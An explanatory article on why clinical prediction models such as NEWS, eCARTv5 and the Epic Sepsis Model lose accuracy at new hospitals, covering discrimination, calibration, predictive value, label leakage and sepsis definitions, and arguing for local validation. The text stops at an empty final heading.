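# Why clinical prediction models lose performance in new hospitals, and what local validation requires

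## What is a clinical prediction model, and how is its performance measured?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning model that uses a patient's data to estimate their risk of a defined outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient already has a condition, such as a malignant tumour. Prognostic models estimate the chance that something will happen within a stated time, such as death within 28 days of an injury. Many hospitals run prognostic models inside the electronic health record, where software recalculates each patient's risk as new results arrive and alerts staff when the risk crosses a set level. The Epic Sepsis Model, supplied with a widely used American record system, works this way.

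*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and notes that very few reach routine care. One reason is that a model can perform well on the patients whose data were used to build it and noticeably worse on others. How much worse depends on the measure used, since a model can lose one kind of accuracy while keeping another.

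### From patient data to an alert

Early-warning scores, which flag ward patients whose condition is getting worse, show how a model leads to an action. A nurse can work out the simplest of them by hand. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) sets out the British National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives 0 to 3 points for each of seven observations: respiration rate, oxygen saturation, use of supplementary oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. For example, an alert patient (0 points) who takes 22 breaths a minute (2) and has an oxygen saturation of 94% (1) on room air (0), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1) scores 7.

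The College's companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), lists the response for each total. At 1 to 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate. At 5 or more, the nurse requests an urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness, and staff repeat the observations at least hourly. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, which considers a transfer to a higher-dependency or intensive care unit. With a pulse of 108, the same patient would have scored 6 and received the urgent response. The totals of 5 and 7 are alert thresholds, meaning that a model score at or above them triggers an action.

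NEWS yields points, and a reader has to learn from data what risk a total of 7 carries. Most prediction models estimate the risk directly. The traditional form is a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, the x's are predictors such as age or heart rate, the b's are their weights, and the intercept a sets the baseline risk. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome, a scale that keeps p between 0 and 1 for any predictor values.

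Newer scores replace the equation with machine learning. One of these is eCARTv5, which Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. It combines 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory values, nursing records and recent trends, in a long series of small decision trees. The model estimates the probability that a patient will be transferred from the ward to intensive care, or die on the ward, within 24 hours of the score. Software rescales this probability to run from 0 to 100, with alert thresholds at 93 (moderate risk) and 97 (high risk). In the main test of the model, patients deteriorated within 24 hours after only 9% of scores of 93 or higher, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% risk.

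Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a decision threshold must be based on the medical consequences of acting or not acting, and that searching for a statistically optimal cut-off is detached from how clinicians work. For example, the ADNEX model estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform advanced surgery when the risk is 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat properly. Net benefit uses this ratio to weigh true positives against false positives. Asked for their own thresholds, clinicians from several countries gave values from 5% to 40%.

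### Discrimination

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher predicted risks to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also known as the c-statistic. Among all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, it is the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. If two patients who deteriorated had predicted risks of 80% and 40%, and two who stayed well had 50% and 10%, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

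No AUROC threshold shows that a model is good enough to use. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out that 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is hard. AUROC also depends on case mix, the distribution of ages, illnesses and severity among the patients, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. It is most useful for comparing models on the same patients. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 admissions at seven hospital campuses in one American health system. eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. The original NEWS reached 0.829, higher than the 0.808 of the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary machine-learning score. The eCARTv5 result calls for some caution because the paper's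 listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCART.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the sum of all the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk overall. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the predicted risks added up to about 353, so the O:E ratio was 1.23.

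Two further measures come from a small regression that an analyst fits to the new patients, with the model's own prediction as the only input:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

With b fixed at 1, the estimate of a is the calibration intercept, ideally 0. A positive value means that predicted risks are too low on average. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a woman with a predicted risk of 20% had a risk nearer 36%. When the analyst estimates b as well, b is the calibration slope, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones), and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. The ADNEX slope was 0.93, so the spread of predicted risks was about right, although the risks were too low overall.

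A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found an almost perfect O:E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of only 0.72. The predictions were accurate up to a risk of about 15% but too high above 20%, where there were few patients. Statisticians therefore ask for a calibration plot, a curve of observed frequency against predicted risk over the whole range. The plot also shows whether errors occur at risks where they would affect treatment. Riley and colleagues judged that this model could still be useful because its predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where the threshold for treatment is likely to lie, and a doctor would probably treat a patient at 40% risk the same as one at 60%.

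A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman's predicted risk would exceed 1%, and at a threshold of 10% the model would recommend advanced surgery for nobody. Real models can have a milder form of this problem. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had one of 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well. But Framingham overestimated risk, and at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. A health service that chose Framingham for its slightly higher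 AUROC would have treated nearly twice as many men, many of whom had an actual risk below 20%.

eCARTv5 has a fault in the other direction. On live data from 21 hospitals its AUROC was 0.828, but the calibration intercept was 0.36, and at the higher scores, where the alerts fire, patients deteriorated more often than the model predicted.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

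Once a hospital sets a threshold, each patient either triggers an alert or does not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it does not. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the outcome. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer, and 316 as low risk, of whom 20 had cancer. Its sensitivity was therefore 414 of 434 (95%), its specificity 296 of 460 (64%) and its PPV 414 of 578 (72%).

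Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right for patients with and without the outcome, but nobody knows which group a patient is in when the alert fires. A nurse responding to an alert needs the PPV, which depends heavily on how common the outcome is. For example, suppose a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% is applied to 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

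| | Outcome frequency 10% | Outcome frequency 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 60 | 12 |
| Missed patients | 40 | 8 |
| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 150 | 110 |
| PPV | 40% | about 11% |

The false alerts hardly change, because nearly everyone in both hospitals is free of the outcome, while the true alerts fall by four fifths. Staff at the first hospital see three false alerts for every two true ones, and staff at the second see about eight for each true one. For an outcome frequency f, the general formula is

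PPV = (sensitivity × f) / (sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f))

Deterioration on a ward is even rarer when counted per score instead of per patient. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, a NEWS of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a specificity of 94.5%. Its PPV was only 9.5%, because roughly one score in 90 was followed by deterioration within 24 hours. A higher threshold raises the PPV but misses more patients. At a NEWS of 7 or more, the PPV was 19.1% and sensitivity fell to 31.5%.

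The two-hospital example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both can differ between real hospitals. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe how a test's accuracy varies with the mix of patients, so moving to a new hospital can change all three figures at once.

AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so some researchers call it misleading for rare outcomes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues disagree. They consider it a valid measure of how well a model ranks patients, and think the mistake is to rely on it to decide whether a model is worth using. Either way, a hospital cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.83 how many alerts a ward will receive or how many of them will be false.

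### Internal, external and local validation

Validation means measuring a model's performance on a set of patients, and how informative the result is depends on which patients are used. Internal validation estimates how well a model would predict for new patients from the same population that supplied its data. It guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data that will not recur. Collins and colleagues showed this effect using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly built a model of death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten random noise variables, using samples of different sizes. With all the data, the AUROC was 0.815. In small samples, the AUROC on the same patients used to build the model ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and was on average much too high.

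Bootstrapping corrects for this. The analyst draws many random samples from the original data, rebuilds the model in each, measures how much better each rebuilt model does on its own sample than on the original data, and subtracts the average difference from the original model's measured performance. A cruder method is to split one dataset at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other. Authors often present this as external validation, but *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is not, because the two parts differ only by chance.

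External validation tests a model on patients from another place or a later time to see whether it still performs well. Churpek and colleagues built eCARTv5 on records from seven hospitals in Illinois, then tested it on 1.8 million past admissions to 21 hospitals in four other states. The AUROC was 0.834 overall and ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three health systems that ran the hospitals. This is good evidence that the model still ranks patients by risk well in new hospitals, although its AUROC at another hospital could fall outside that range. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues call a single external validation "only a snapshot" of one place, period and patient population, and they recommend a local study before any hospital puts a model into use.

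Local validation is external validation at the hospital that intends to use the model, on its own patients, records and workflow. It tests whether the model's predicted risks and alerts are currently accurate there. Results from other hospitals can suggest that they are but cannot establish it. Even within the single health system that Edelson and colleagues studied, the AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 at one campus to 0.870 at another.

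A model's performance depends on the hospital's records as well as its patients. For 162,335 admissions, Churpek and colleagues compared eCARTv5 scores calculated in real time with scores recalculated later from the stored records. The live system produced 12% more scores, and its AUROC was slightly lower (0.817 against 0.825). They suggest that staff had since corrected some values and backdated some vital signs, making the stored records cleaner than the data available in real time.

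## What did independent tests of the Epic Sepsis Model find?

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, and doctors can often be sure of the diagnosis only in hindsight. Epic Systems supplies a model that flags these patients early, and 56% of American hospitals and health systems used the company's record system in 2021. Outside researchers have tested the model at hospitals in several states. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUROCs for the first version as low as 0.47, which is worse than chance. The second version has reached an AUROC of 0.92 at one hospital.

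### Version 1 and its spread

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the equation's weights small to limit overfitting. Epic built and tested it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The output is a score from 0 to 100 representing the patient's estimated probability of developing sepsis.

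Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset of each case to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who later helped lead a test of the model, objects to both choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He points out that hospitals and departments bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases, so the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

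Epic released the model in 2018. By June 2021, it had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Those customers could find an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, but they had almost no independent evidence to compare it with.

The exception was *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a small study with an Epic employee among its authors. It examined 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals that had licensed the model in 2017, and it too identified sepsis from billing codes. The AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the early-warning score already in use there. At an alert threshold of 5, the PPV was 44%, which is high for a sepsis alert, but 18% of these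 hospitalisations carried a sepsis code. The published figures imply a specificity of about 81%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be only about 21% at a hospital where 7% of patients had sepsis. The alerts also came late, with scores reaching the threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis.

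### The Michigan study of 2021

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used the records of 38,455 adult hospitalisations at the university's health system, Michigan Medicine, between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with billing codes supported by clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

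The AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic's documents had led customers to expect. The researchers also judged the calibration poor. They used an alert threshold of 6, which Michigan Medicine had adopted and which was within Epic's suggested range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

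The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, PPV 12%). Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who re-examined patients each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have needed 109 evaluations per case.

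The researchers also compared the alerts with the treatment doctors had given unaided. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. It did not flag another 1,709 patients with sepsis, of whom 60% received timely antibiotics anyway and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

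### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the configuration hypothetical and said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model on patients. It considered a threshold of 6 low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also said staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model. In response to the complaint that the model was secret, Epic said customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

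Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alert. A higher threshold would have removed many of the 6,128 false alerts, but it would also have lowered a sensitivity that was already only 33%. Changing the threshold could not have closed the gap between AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.76, because the AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds. The figure of 183 patients is correct, but at the threshold tested the model produced about 38 alerts for each of them.

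An Epic spokesperson also said that the system had helped to save thousands of lives, and referred to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in mortality among patients with sepsis. A single-centre comparison published in 2023 also found lower mortality. Among patients who scored at least 5 and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality was 24.3% before the hospital began using the model and 15.9% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements in care over the same period, and the paper presented the result as a reason for stronger studies. The result is also compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alert that ranks patients poorly can still speed up treatment for some of them while prompting many unnecessary checks.

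Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He said the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and that the Michigan researchers had left out scores that crossed the threshold only after a clinician had intervened. Timing greatly affects the model's measured accuracy. When another Michigan team tested version 1 using only data from before patients had received treatment or tests, it was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

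### Nine hospitals and two emergency departments

The Michigan study covered one academic centre, so it could not show whether the results there were unusual. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a research letter by Patrick Lyons and colleagues, addressed this question using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team and included them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

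| Hospital | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses at once and more patients with cancer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests this may be because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

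The link between sepsis frequency and AUROC comes mainly from hospitals A and B, where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was close to 0.5. Among the other seven hospitals, there is little relation between the two. Hospital H had an average sepsis rate and an AUROC of 0.60, while E had a higher rate and an AUROC of 0.70, so a hospital could not have predicted its own AUROC from its sepsis rate alone. Hospitals A and B also accounted for about 41% of all encounters, so the model performed worst at hospitals that treated a large share of the network's patients.

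Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and obtained an average AUROC of 0.65. None of the 11 reached 0.76, the lower end of Epic's range. Results differed between sites far more than chance would explain, so the average is of limited use to any one hospital.

The tests above all covered admitted patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston, using 145,885 visits in 2023. It applied the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points on a scale of organ dysfunction. By this definition, 5,433 visits (3.7%) involved sepsis. At the same threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 4.9% of visits, compared with 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan. Much of that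 difference is probably because many emergency patients are not ill enough to be admitted.

Over the whole hospital stay, sensitivity was 41% and PPV 31%, both better than in Michigan. But these figures count alerts that came after sepsis had begun, as happened in half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes. When the researchers counted only alerts in the six hours before onset, PPV fell to 7.6% and sensitivity to 14.7%. Even that sensitivity is overstated, because the calculation leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times. Including them lowers sensitivity to 10% (550 of 5,433 patients).

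The Houston alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that the patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and on low incomes, differed from those whose records Epic had used. They did not measure accuracy separately for each group, so their data cannot confirm this.

### Version 2 in four health systems

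Epic had by then replaced the model with version 2, released in August 2022. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development of the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted decision trees, as eCARTv5 does, and the Sepsis-3 definition. Each hospital can now train the model further on its own past patients.

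Andrew Wong, the first author of the 2021 study, also led the main test of version 2 of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital. Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. All four systems had trained version 2 on their own records beforehand. After going live, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently on the same patients, which allowed a direct comparison.

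Each system could choose its own alert threshold, so the researchers found the score that would flag 60% of patients with sepsis at each system and compared the results at those scores. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| With sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
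| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 encounters | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Epic's own tests of version 2 had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the developer's. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

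Two studies at Michigan allow a rough comparison of versions 1 and 2. In the 2021 study, version 1 flagged 18% of hospitalisations, with a PPV of 12% and a sensitivity of 33%. In the later study, version 2 flagged about 19% of encounters at its 60% threshold, with a PPV of 13%. Version 2 could detect far more of the sepsis cases while flagging a similar share of patients, but the later study used a different outcome definition and also included emergency patients who went home.

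The model's AUROC was highest at MetroHealth (0.92), where its PPV was 20%. At Oregon, the AUROC was lower (0.85) but the PPV was higher (26%), because sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients. Even the best PPV means roughly three false alerts for each true one, counting each patient once. When the researchers scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV was only 2% to 4%.

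The true sensitivity is also lower than 60%. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because the model is unreliable then. They excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting these patients as missed lowers a nominal sensitivity of 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

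Two features of the design may have inflated version 2's measured performance. Its alerts were live, so they could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that help to define a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely, because all four systems were already using version 1 alerts and sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels. Every site had also trained the model locally, so the results do not show how version 2 performs without local training.

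### Why a hospital cannot copy another's threshold

Epic reported that, as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still ran version 1 of the model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. With either version, the easiest way to choose an alert threshold is to ask a similar hospital what it uses.

The four health systems show the risk of using another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer, because it needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60%. Staff would have had little reason to notice. They would have received fewer alerts, a larger share of those alerts would probably have been correct, and the additional missed patients would have generated no alert. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have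 caught more than 60% of its cases, but its wards would have had to deal with many more false alerts.

Emory's threshold was 37 and MetroHealth's was 35, so the two could have swapped thresholds with little harm, but nobody could have known that without data from both. Each system had also trained the model on its own records, so a score of 37 at Emory may not indicate the same risk as a score of 37 at Michigan.

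Agreeing on a target sensitivity does not solve the problem either. At 60% sensitivity, Michigan's staff would have had to assess about 190 patients per 1,000 encounters and MetroHealth's about 50. A rapid response team that could manage MetroHealth's workload might be overwhelmed by Michigan's, and Michigan might reasonably accept a lower sensitivity in return for fewer alerts. Wong and colleagues chose 60% to make the sites comparable, and a hospital has no particular reason to adopt it.

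Epic said in 2021 that each health system must set its own thresholds, and the results for version 2 support that advice. A large centre can collect the data needed to do this in a few months. Emory's figures came from two months of encounters, which included 1,880 sepsis cases, and Michigan's came from four months, which included 1,345.

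## How much of a performance gap comes from the way the test is done?

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model and Michigan reported 0.63, but they used different patients and different definitions and timings of sepsis. Later studies each kept the patients and scores the same and changed only the method of testing. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.47 depending on how early in the stay scoring stopped, from 0.94 to 0.85 depending on the definition of sepsis, and from 0.86 to 0.62 depending on whether the researchers evaluated each hospitalisation or each prediction. By comparison, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals that Patrick Lyons's team studied.

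### Predictions made before clinicians acted

An alert is most useful before staff suspect sepsis, and staff often suspect it before the patient meets any formal definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 (4.9%) of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

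Version 1 scored every patient every 20 minutes. The researchers calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with other cut-offs. For every cut-off except discharge, they also excluded scores from after the patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Scores counted until | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 |
| Patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
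| First order for fluids | 0.61 |
| First order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| First order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
| First order for lactate or blood cultures | 0.49 |
| First of any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The 0.87 figure includes scores from after sepsis began, which come too late to serve as a warning. The 0.62 figure is close to the 0.63 in the 2021 study, which also excluded scores from after onset. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 38% of sepsis cases before the patients met the criteria, but only 20% before staff had acted.

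A model's score can reflect a doctor's suspicion that is already in the record, which researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient, suspects sepsis and orders cultures and antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor, so the patient's score rises at the next update and crosses the threshold. An hour later the patient meets the sepsis criteria. If the test counts all scores before onset, the alert is recorded as a correct early warning, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

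Clinicians' orders alone can contain a lot of information about a patient's risk. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained a model on 42.9 million admissions using only demographics, admission details and the first day's hospital charges, which list what staff ordered and did. The model had no vital signs, test results or notes. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two hospitals. The patients differed, so the comparison is loose, but clinicians' actions clearly supplied much of the predictive information.

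Leakage explains only part of the fall at Michigan. Records also contain less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, so perhaps three fifths of the Epic model's fall would have happened even if it had not used orders.

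Version 2 depends less on what doctors have already done. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently over 198,494 encounters at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded predictions made after the first order for cultures or for intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order.

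They nevertheless concluded that performance before clinical recognition had not significantly degraded, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.14. Under the same restriction, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that merely lost useful information should do worse on both measures. Both changes would make sense if the restriction also removed many patients who never had a lactate test. Such patients are mostly easy to rank as low risk, and sepsis would be more common among the remaining patients. The 0.75 would then reflect a harder comparison as well as the loss of clues from doctors' actions. The four-system study by Wong and colleagues supports this explanation. It kept patients without a lactate order in the comparison, and stopping at the first lactate order lowered version 2's AUROC by at most 0.02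 at any site.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No laboratory test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to patient records. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three of these rules. Sepsis-3 uses cultures and antibiotics as the sign of a suspected infection. SEP-1, which American hospitals use for quality reporting, requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

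| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. One possible reason is that SEP-1 relies on vital signs and blood counts that the model also uses as inputs, while the Adult Sepsis Event depends partly on a doctor's decision to continue antibiotics for days. But the PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, which identified more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. A vendor could therefore accurately report the best AUROC using SEP-1 and the best PPV using Sepsis-3.

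The choice of patients mattered more than the definition of sepsis. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those met the Sepsis-3 definition. The model can easily rank such patients below seriously ill ones. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The two Michigan studies of version 1 covered only hospitalised patients, so comparing their AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63 with the 0.89 for version 2 overstates the improvement.

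Two teams can also apply the same definition differently. Sepsis-3 does not say exactly when sepsis begins, and researchers variously use the time of organ dysfunction, the time of suspected infection, or whichever came first. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three kinds of model on intensive care records from a Boston hospital using each of these onset times. The best model's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the others' when all used the same onset time, but changing the onset time moved a single model's AUROC by up to 0.06. The weakest model scored 0.844 when tested against the time of suspected infection, while the strongest scored 0.829 when tested against whichever event came first, so a reader comparing papers that reported these two results would have chosen the weaker model.

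Much of this difference arose because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and which patients this removed depended on how they interpreted the onset time. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three interpretations, the weakest model's spread across them shrank from 0.064 to 0.015.

The formal onset of sepsis can also come later than doctors would want to start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes from eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A Sepsis-3 test counts an alert two hours before onset as early, even though it comes five hours after the average time these clinicians recommended.

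### One score per patient or every score

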